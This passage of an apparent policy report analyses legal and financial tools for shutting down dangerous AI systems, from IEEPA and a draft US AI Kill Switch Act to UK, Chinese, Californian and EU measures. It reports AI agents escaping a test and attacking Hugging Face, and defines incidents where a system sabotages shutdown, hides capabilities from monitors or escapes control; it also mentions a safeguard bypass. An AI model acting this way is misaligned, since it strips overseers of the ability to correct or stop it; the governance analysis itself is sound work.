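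IEEPA also exempts personal communications and trade in informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020 federal judges relied on these exemptions when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, though this argument would be less convincing for an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

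The U.S. Supreme Court set a further limit in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then used IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six of the nine justices concluded that none of the nine verbs in the relevant provision, which include "block", "compel" and "prohibit", gives the President the power to raise revenue. They did not examine whether the emergencies were genuine.

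A stop order is easier to justify under those verbs than a tax, because it prohibits an activity. But the justices read the emergency statute as closely as they would any other. In a passage that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Chief Justice Roberts applied the "major questions doctrine", under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political importance, and he saw no exception for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that the passage is not binding precedent. Even so, a President who used IEEPA to shut down a leading AI model would probably have to persuade these three justices that Congress had clearly allowed it.

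Court review can also be slow. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026, more than a year after Trump announced the first of them. A company could similarly have to keep its system offline for months under an order that a court later found unlawful.

### Senator Sanders's declaration

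On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view, AI is a national emergency", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. His statement changed no law, and no vote followed it. Only the President can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

The same sentence from President Trump would not have stopped an AI system either, because he would also have had to name a statute that fit the danger. Congress does not appear to have written any standby emergency power specifically for AI.

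Congress can restrict AI by passing a law, whether or not there is an emergency. A bill from Sanders would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but Gioino reports that it has not moved since the Senate sent it to committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though Trump could still veto it. Until a bill becomes law, Sanders's declaration can add political pressure, much like a non-binding designation, but it gives no official the legal authority to issue an order.

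### The United Kingdom

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does not require a separate declaration of emergency. The government makes emergency regulations, normally by Order in Council, and states in them what the emergency is. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone.

An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. It must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or arise from war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, energy supplies and communications, so an AI agent that disabled British hospitals could meet the test. The regulations must also be necessary to deal with the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers cannot use the Act if existing law would deal with the emergency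 quickly and effectively enough.

If these conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning property and banning specified activities. Ministers could therefore order a data centre to disconnect an AI system. They could not change the Human Rights Act or create an offence with a prison sentence longer than three months.

Parliament has tighter control over these powers than Congress has over an American national emergency. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after the government makes them, although it can make new ones. The courts can also strike down the regulations. An American emergency that the President wants to keep normally continues unless two-thirds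 of each chamber of Congress vote to override his veto.

The British government appears never to have used these powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic it relied instead on an existing public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Nobody knows, therefore, how strictly a court would apply the emergency powers' conditions to an unfamiliar technology.

The Act also applies only when the threatened damage is in the United Kingdom, though the event can take place abroad. If an agent ran in a London data centre and harmed only Kenyan hospitals, British ministers could not use the Act to stop it, even if an international panel had designated the event an emergency.

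### China

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. A county government can deal with an ordinary incident, while city, provincial or national authorities take over more serious ones. In an accident, for example, the responsible government can restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might spread the harm. Those powers seem broad enough to cover the computers running a dangerous AI system.

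The law has no separate category for AI, so officials would probably have to treat an AI event as an accident or a public security incident to use the law's powers. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks officials should guard against. The plan divides work among officials but does not itself create new powers over companies. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

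The revised law requires measures to be proportionate to the danger, and the responsible government must end them once the danger is under control. The measures can continue without a vote in the legislature. A company can in principle challenge an official order in court, but the Communist Party controls the courts, so the company would have little chance of blocking an order that senior leaders supported.

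China's constitution separately provides for a state of emergency. The legislature's standing committee can declare one for the whole country or for entire provinces, and the State Council can declare one for parts of a province. China locked down Wuhan without declaring one, and it could probably also stop an AI system without doing so.

### Suspending human rights duties

Emergency measures can conflict with human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as privacy and freedom of expression and movement. The covenant binds more than 170 states, including the United States, Ireland and Kenya. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

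Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend, or "derogate" from, some of its duties during a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The measures can go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It can never suspend certain protections, including the right to life and the prohibition of torture.

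Article 4 also requires an official proclamation of the emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, stated in its *General Comment No. 29* (2001) that the state that wants to derogate must issue the proclamation under its own constitution and laws. A finding by an international AI panel could not replace the proclamation.

A panel's finding could help a state prove that an event was grave, but the state could derogate only if the event threatened the life of that particular nation. If an AI agent in Ireland harmed only Kenya, Kenya might be able to derogate, but Ireland would struggle to do so even if the panel had declared a worldwide emergency.

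Most orders against an AI system would not require a derogation. The Covenant protects individuals, not companies, and it already allows some restrictions on expression that are necessary for national security or public order. Derogation would matter more if a government cut off a region's internet access for weeks or detained people without the usual safeguards. States do not always derogate, even when they take broad emergency measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Estonia and Latvia gave notice of derogations, while the United Kingdom imposed lockdowns without derogating.

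National courts can review whether a derogation is justified. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a similar emergency clause, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2004 most of the judges hearing the case in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that an emergency existed. The court still ruled against the detention power because it was disproportionate and did not apply to British suspects who posed the same threat.

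### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an emergency power specifically for AI. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to House records, it was introduced on 23 July 2026. It will lapse when the current session ends in early January unless Congress passes it first.

A draft bill dated 13 July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a system if a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The President would not have to declare a national emergency, and the threat would not have to come from abroad, so the bill would fill the main gap that IEEPA leaves.

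A covered incident can take four forms:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which the draft defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

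Only the second form requires actual harm, so the government could step in early. But the definition of lost control is so broad that many ordinary malfunctions might count as the pursuit of an unintended goal, which would give the Secretary a great deal of discretion. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The draft excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the attack. The better reading is probably that the agents left the test when they left the test environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when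 a system escapes.

The draft also covers only large commercial developers. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must make the technology available to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A criminal who stole a model would normally not be covered, and a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use might not be either. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

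A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The maximum penalty for disobeying would be $20 million a day.

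The draft sets no end date for an order. The Secretary must report each order to Congress but would not need its approval. The Secretary must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdowns, but the draft does not expressly require this for individual emergency orders. This is a serious omission if hospitals or power companies rely on the system.

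In statements published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, one supporter of the bill notes that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill's requirement to maintain that ability may prove as important as the emergency power, because a company without it could not carry out a shutdown order.

### California's recommendations

California is considering a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a shutdown capability. After the escapes of 2026 he changed course and ordered state agencies to recommend new safeguards by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He published the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that week.

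California's governor proposes independent testing throughout a model's development and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

Under a proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order the shutdown of an AI model if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate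 what had happened.

The company would have the first chance to contain the danger. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could use its power if the company refused to act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the state could step in if the company was unable to act. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and let independent experts test them regularly. The report notes that disabling a model already running on independent outside servers is difficult.

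California's proposal covers imminent danger, while the federal draft requires an incident to have occurred. California could therefore act before an agent reached a hospital, but it would have to defend a prediction in court. The federal test may be easier to meet, because a log of a system blocking a shutdown instruction is evidence of a past event. California's proposal has a clearer rule for ending an order.

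The recommendations have no legal force, and California does not yet have the proposed shutdown power. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. A separate proposed ballot initiative would let a new state commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

Neither the federal draft nor the accounts of California's plan make an international designation a condition for acting. But a finding by respected foreign experts could be especially useful in California, where the state would need compelling evidence of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

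### Triggers, time limits and abuse

The case against broad emergency powers is that officials may use them when there is no real emergency, or keep them after an emergency has passed. A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company for political reasons. The libertarian Cato Institute warns that many American states already define disasters broadly enough to include almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. Once a disaster is declared, many of these laws let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

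The Cato Institute wants legislators to limit emergency powers before a crisis. It points out that states reformed their emergency laws only after governors used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

For AI, it proposes that a governor should need objective, verifiable findings before declaring an emergency. These could come from a technical body independent of the company involved and concern a specific kind of event, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. Public anxiety or an unverified warning from a laboratory would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need new evidence and another vote,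 and the law would list the powers officials could use.

Strict triggers may delay action until it is too late. The Cato Institute answers that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. That is true of the time limits, because the legislature votes after the governor has acted. It is less convincing for the trigger, because an independent body might need days to establish what an AI agent had done, especially if the company was slow to hand over its records.

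A looser trigger also has drawbacks. Shutting down the wrong system could interrupt medical care or payments, and officials who raised several false alarms would find it harder to persuade people during a real emergency. The federal draft is open to this objection because it defines lost control broadly and sets no end date for orders.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring stronger evidence the longer an order lasts. An official might be able to suspend a system for 48 hours on reasonable grounds, through an order that could be challenged in court immediately. Keeping the system offline for longer would require a finding by an independent technical body, and any extension beyond 14 days would require a vote in the legislature. An international panel could supply the independent finding. The country could then act before the panel did, and the panel's designation would help determine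 whether the order continued.

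## Whether a designation can commit public money

Switching off an AI system costs a government little, but repairing the damage can be expensive. Hospitals may need new computers, patients need care in the meantime, and investigators have to find every copy of the system. A designation could oblige states to pay an international body, release money that such a body already holds, or release money inside a state. Under current rules it rarely does any of these by itself, because somebody else has to make a separate budget decision.

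### Duties to pay an international body

Article 17(2) of the UN Charter requires members to bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The Assembly sets each member's share, called an assessed contribution, mainly according to national income. The United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget and China about 20 percent.

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the force in the Congo. The Soviet government argued that only the Security Council could commit members to such spending. The General Assembly asked for a legal opinion, and in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organisation. The Court saw no reason to limit the word "expenses"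 to routine administration. It also held that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, so the Assembly could finance operations that served the UN's purposes.

The same reasoning would cover an AI emergency. If the Assembly sent a UN team to help Kenya restore its hospitals and put the cost in the budget, a state that had voted against the mission would still owe its share. The debt would come from the Assembly's budget vote, which needs a two-thirds majority, and not from a panel's finding that an emergency existed. Declaring a PHEIC creates no debt either, because the International Health Regulations set no sum that states must pay after a declaration.

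Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. States should pay within 30 days of receiving the Secretary-General's letter each January, but only a minority do, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Venezuela and eight other countries lost their votes in early 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026).

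A large debtor can avoid this penalty fairly easily. ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre, notes that the UN credits partial payments to the oldest debts. A state can therefore keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below the limit. China Daily (2026) reports that a UN spokesperson confirmed the United States paid no UN dues in 2025. The newsletter casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, puts American arrears at about $3.9 billion at the end of September 2025, slightly below the amount at which the country would lose its vote in 2026. Even if it lost that vote, it would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council.

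Other members may also be reluctant to apply the rule to a powerful state. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote, and the Assembly went almost its entire session without formal votes to avoid a confrontation. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty and reserved the right to withhold its own dues. The UN cannot seize a member's money, so when a large contributor withholds its dues, the UN has to cut spending or pay its bills late.

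### Money that international bodies already hold

International bodies can respond faster if they already have money in an account. The World Health Organization and the World Bank both set up funds for this purpose after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but with very different conditions for payment.

The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies can release money within 24 hours of a request, according to WHO's *Allocations*. The fund can pay out without a PHEIC. In 2026 it paid $50,000 for the investigation of an undiagnosed respiratory illness and $1.5 million for the health response to earthquakes in Venezuela. WHO officials approve the payments themselves, so a large payment can follow a declaration quickly. On 17 May 2026, the Director-General declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and the fund released $500,000. Three days later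 he announced that he had approved another $3.4 million, according to a WHO (2026) transcript.

The fund's weakness is its size. It released nearly $30 million in 2025 but received $10.6 million, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*. It started 2026 with $19.5 million, a WHO emergency director said in Health Policy Watch's *Grim warning of dwindling funds for emergencies*. States had contributed or pledged about the same amount again by mid-November, but contributions are voluntary, and no declaration obliges anyone to refill the fund.

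The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility worked more like an insurance policy. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, and they would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met the conditions in the contract. These included the number of cases and deaths, the spread between countries, the rate of growth, and a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. An outside company, AIR Worldwide, checked the figures. Neither the WHO nor the World Bank could order a payment just by judging the situation to be serious.

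A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) was not one of the conditions for a payout from the World Bank's pandemic insurance facility. The WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Congo in July 2019, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. COVID-19 met the last condition, on its growth rate, on 31 March 2020, according to Artemis, a news service covering this kind of insurance. AIR Worldwide confirmed this on 16 April, 77 days after the WHO declared a PHEIC over COVID-19. The facility then allocated $195.84 million to more than 60 countries, which received the last of the money by the end of September. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

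Critics said the money came too late to contain the disease, and they have the better argument because the fund was meant to stop outbreaks early. The World Bank could point out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the global total, when the conditions were met, according to its *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020). But those countries had reported 35,195 cases by 24 April, before the facility had announced how it would divide the money.

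Numerical conditions would suit an AI emergency even less. Insurers can count Ebola deaths, but nobody keeps comparable weekly figures on AI agents, and an agent could do most of its damage before anybody had measured how fast it was growing. A fund that one official can open pays out faster but is easier to misuse, which may be one reason states put so little money into such funds.

A designation can still help an international body raise or redirect money. After the May 2026 declaration, the UN's relief chief allocated up to $60 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund, which pays for humanitarian aid (Guldogan 2026, *UN allocates $60 million as Ebola outbreak spreads in Central Africa*). The board of the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank made up to $220.6 million available. About 80 percent of that, $175.7 million, came from projects already under way, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic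 Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response*, so countries had expected to spend it on something else.

The total fell well short of the need. In June the WHO and the African Union's health agency announced a six-month plan costing US$518 million, according to The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Two weeks later, donors had handed over less than 10 percent of their pledges, as The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026) reported. In mid-July the WHO still had less than half the money it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). An AI emergency would lack Ebola's familiarity and its established system of donors, and no international fund for one appears to exist.

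### Spending by the United States

A state's legislature normally controls public spending. The US Constitution's Appropriations Clause provides that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" unless Congress has appropriated it by law, and a treaty cannot replace that law. The United States could therefore owe money under a binding designation while its officials had no legal way to pay it. Similarly, the United States owed Mexico a review of Medellín's case, but American courts had no power to order one.

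The Antideficiency Act applies the same principle to individual officials. They may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, or sign a contract before Congress has appropriated the money for it. Agencies may accept unpaid work in an emergency that threatens life or property, so cybersecurity staff could keep working if their funding ran out, but they would not be paid until Congress provided the money. An official who knowingly breaks the spending rules can face up to two years in prison, although prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone.

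Congress can also provide money in advance and let an official decide when to use it. In 2021 it did this for cyberattacks by creating the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund by declaring a "significant incident", after consulting the National Cyber Director. The Secretary must make the decision personally and must find that:

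- an incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently;
- it has caused or will probably cause demonstrable harm to American national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety;
- other available resources are probably insufficient.

A declaration lasts up to 120 days and is renewable. It lets CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, pay for work such as analysing malicious software, searching networks for intruders and replacing damaged equipment, but it does not give anyone the power to stop an AI system.

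Congress gave the fund $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The White House (2026) estimated in its 2027 budget proposal that the fund would have $80 million left at the start of October 2026, after spending $20 million during the previous year. Without that spending, the balance would be nearly $100 million. The proposal includes no new money for 2027. According to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), the 2022 instalment was still intact when the 2026 financial year began, which suggests that no secretary had made much use of the fund. The legal powers last until 15 November 2028, but the money expires six weeks earlier.

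The fund would work well if an AI agent broke into American hospitals, because the underlying definition of an incident covers threats to computer systems and the information in them. It would be much less useful if a chatbot helped somebody make a pathogen, because that need not involve an attack on a computer system. The Secretary could open the fund without an international designation or keep it closed despite one, but could also cite a designation as evidence of harm.

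The President can draw more money from the federal disaster relief fund. He can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act whenever he decides that states need federal help to save lives or protect property, so the cause could be an AI system. Spending on a single emergency can exceed $5 million only if he finds that further help is needed immediately, and he must report this to Congress. These declarations cover only emergencies in the United States, so the fund would not pay for repairs in Kenya.

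### The United Kingdom's Contingencies Fund

British ministers also need Parliament's authority to spend, but the Treasury can lend departments money from the Contingencies Fund for spending that is too urgent to wait for a vote. Parliament then considers the request in the usual way, and the department repays the advance from the money Parliament approves.

The fund is large compared with the international ones. The law normally limits it to 2 percent of the spending that Parliament authorised in the previous year, and in early 2020 that limit was about £10.6 billion. Parliament temporarily raised the limit to 50 percent when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Payments do not require a British or international declaration of emergency, so a designation would matter only if it helped persuade the Treasury that a payment was urgent.

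A department still needs a legal power to do what it plans to spend the money on. The International Development Act 2002 lets ministers help people abroad after "a natural or man-made disaster or other emergency". Britain could therefore pay to treat patients in Kenya, even though the Civil Contingencies Act would not let ministers stop an agent in London that harmed only Kenya.

### Emergency money in the European Union

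The EU has several sources of emergency money, but a finding by an international body does not automatically release money from any of them. Article 122(2) TFEU, which has the broadest test, lets the Council give financial help to a member state in severe difficulties caused by natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences beyond its control". The Commission must first make a proposal, and the Council decides by qualified majority.

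A cyberattack by an AI agent that shut down a country's hospitals or payment systems could meet that test. A state that hosted the agent might have more trouble meeting it. If a panel had told Ireland that an agent in an Irish data centre was dangerous and Ireland had left it running, other governments could argue that the damage was not beyond Ireland's control, so the designation would make it harder for Ireland to get money.

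Help under Article 122 can be large but slow. In April 2020 the Commission proposed a scheme of up to €100 billion in loans to protect jobs during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council approved it in May, but the scheme became available only in September, after every member state had provided a guarantee.

The EU Solidarity Fund would probably not cover an AI event as such. It helps states after natural disasters and, since 2020, during major public health emergencies. A disease outbreak that someone caused with the help of AI could qualify if it cost the state enough, but a power grid wrecked in the same way would not. The affected state has to apply within 12 weeks of the first damage, and the European Parliament and the Council must approve the money. The Commission proposed most of the fund's COVID-19 payments only in March 2021, a year after the pandemic reached Europe, although some states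 received advances.

The Cybersecurity Reserve is the best fit of the three for an agent that breaks into computers. The EU created it in 2025 under the Cyber Solidarity Act. It pays private security companies to be on call for serious cyber incidents, so an affected state receives experts instead of cash. National cyber authorities can ask for help, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, should reply within 48 hours. The reserve has a budget of about €36 million over three years, which would pay for little help per country if several needed it at once. Countries outside the EU can use the reserve only if they take part in the EU's Digital Europe funding programme on terms that allow it, and Kenya does not.

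### A worked example

Suppose the agent in Ireland disables the hospitals in Kenya and also damages hospitals in the United States and Ireland. An international panel designates the event an AI emergency and recommends a six-month response costing $200 million. Kenya needs $140 million of this, the United States $40 million and Ireland $20 million.

The table shows what might be available in the first few weeks if the WHO and the UN's relief fund each provide as much as they did in the first week of the 2026 Ebola emergency, which is a generous assumption. The figures for Kenya's own fund and the EU's experts are invented.

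| Source | Who approves it | Amount | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO contingency fund | The Director-General | $3.9 million | Kenya, for health care |
| UN Central Emergency Response Fund | The UN relief chief | $60 million | Kenya, for humanitarian aid |
| Kenya's Contingencies Fund | The finance minister, who must then seek parliament's approval | $20 million | Kenya |
| US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | The Secretary of Homeland Security | $40 million | The United States |
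| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | ENISA, at Ireland's request | Experts worth $5 million | Ireland |
| Total | | $128.9 million | |

The response is $71.1 million short. Kenya lacks $56.1 million, and Ireland lacks $15 million, which its parliament could easily provide. The United States has all the money it needs, and its cyber fund has at least $40 million left. But the fund's grants can go only to American public bodies and private organisations, and it is doubtful that even its technical help could extend to a hospital in Nairobi.

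Each approval in the table is a separate decision, and the designation doesn't require any of them. Kenya could appeal to donors, but donors can be slow to pay what they pledge, as they were with the Ebola plan. The General Assembly could instead divide the $71.1 million among the UN's members. At their regular budget shares, the United States would owe about $15.6 million and China about $14.2 million, so if both withheld payment, the UN would be short more than 40 percent of the total.

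States could avoid much of this delay by paying into an AI emergency fund beforehand. The fund's rules could let its director release a first payment of, say, $25 million to an affected state as soon as the panel made its finding, and require a vote of the contributing states for anything more. A designation would then release money within a day, and a mistaken one could cost contributors no more than the first payment. Legislatures would still have to approve the deposits, but they could do so before anyone knew which company or country the first emergency would involve.

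## Which national tools can stop or restrict an AI system

The agent in the worked example would keep running until someone who controls it, its network connection or its electricity stopped it. None of the main national tools for compelling that person to stop it requires an international designation, though officials could cite one as evidence when they ask a company or a judge to act.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that American lawmakers called for a "kill switch" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But powerful systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the servers running the agent's program,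 the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and stopping one can leave work going on at another. Stopping all six would still not undo messages the agent had already sent or payments it had made.

The table lists the main tools, roughly from the narrowest to the broadest. The legal details are American unless it says otherwise.

| Tool | Who signs | Legal basis | Emergency declaration? | Speed | Main weakness |
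|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Any official | None needed | No | Minutes, if the company agrees | The company can refuse |
| Export control | The Commerce Department | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | No | Hours | It controls who has access, not whether the system runs |
| Order from an industry regulator | The regulator | A statute for that industry | Usually no | Hours to days | It covers one industry |
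| Infrastructure direction (Australia) | The responsible minister | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Part 3A | No | Probably hours to days | The threat must be to Australia |
| Court injunction | A judge | A legal claim against somebody the court can bind | No | Hours to weeks | It needs evidence and a defendant |
| Network disconnection | The President | Communications Act, section 706 | Yes; for cables, a state or threat of war | Untested | Officials must find every connection |
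| Power disconnection | The Energy Secretary or a utility | No statute written for the purpose | Depends on the statute | Untested | Backup generators |

### Voluntary requests

A government can ask a company to stop a system even when it has no legal power to force the company to do so. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the US government's request, and released it in July. Perez writes that the government's influence rested on voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a federal AI safety institute in August 2024.

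A request is the quickest tool if the developer can see what its system is doing and agrees that it is dangerous. Developers also have their own reasons to act. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, though development continued. Axios reports that OpenAI also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which one AI system would monitor others. Such procedures could work faster than any government order, but OpenAI would decide what counts as severe.

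Companies have promised little about systems that are already running. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment in some circumstances, but not for halting a model in operation. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not mention halting a system either. Developers went a little further in the Paris Declaration, where they promised shutdown mechanisms.

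A request can also fail when the company is willing to comply. A developer may have licensed its model to another business that runs its own copy, and it may have no technical means of stopping that copy.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, in a programme it ran with the US government.

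Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so Perez's account relies on Anthropic's statements and press reports. An executive order on AI that President Trump had signed a week earlier did not supply a legal basis. It provided for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models, and stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval before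 release.

The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national-security reasons, even if the President has not declared an emergency. The department's regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's employees. The department can also write to a single company to say it needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a rule.

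It is less clear that an ordinary user of Fable 5 received an export. Users sent questions to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but not the model itself. The department has generally treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export. The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a weapon, but that would hardly justify blocking every request from every foreigner. A court may never settle the question, because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

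Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot properly judge the factual objections, but the objection about process is convincing for the same reason. If the government was right about the danger, a published finding would have helped other developers check their models for the same weakness.

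By 26 June, the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, regained access for its users on 30 June, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez considers this staged return valuable because most AI laws that provide for stopping a system do not specify when it may resume.

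The directive shows that the US government can take a leading AI model offline within hours, although the shutdown was almost accidental. The directive only barred foreigners from access, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so Americans lost access to both models too. A developer that builds such checks could keep its system running under a similar directive. Export controls would also do little to stop an agent that had escaped its developer's control, since the agent would not need a customer account to keep running.

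### Regulators of particular industries

Industry regulators have some of the clearest powers to stop a machine. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every aircraft of that type in the United States. The order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA did not need a court order or a declaration of national emergency, and it acted before investigators had established the causes, which included faulty flight-control software in both crashes. It lifted the order in November 2020, after setting out the software changes and other corrections required before each aircraft could fly again.

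China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Each acted under its own law, and none needed an international body to designate the crashes as an emergency. Regulators can therefore halt the use of a technology almost worldwide within days if they already have similar powers and recognise the same danger. However, aviation regulators had decades of shared standards to rely on, which AI regulators lack.

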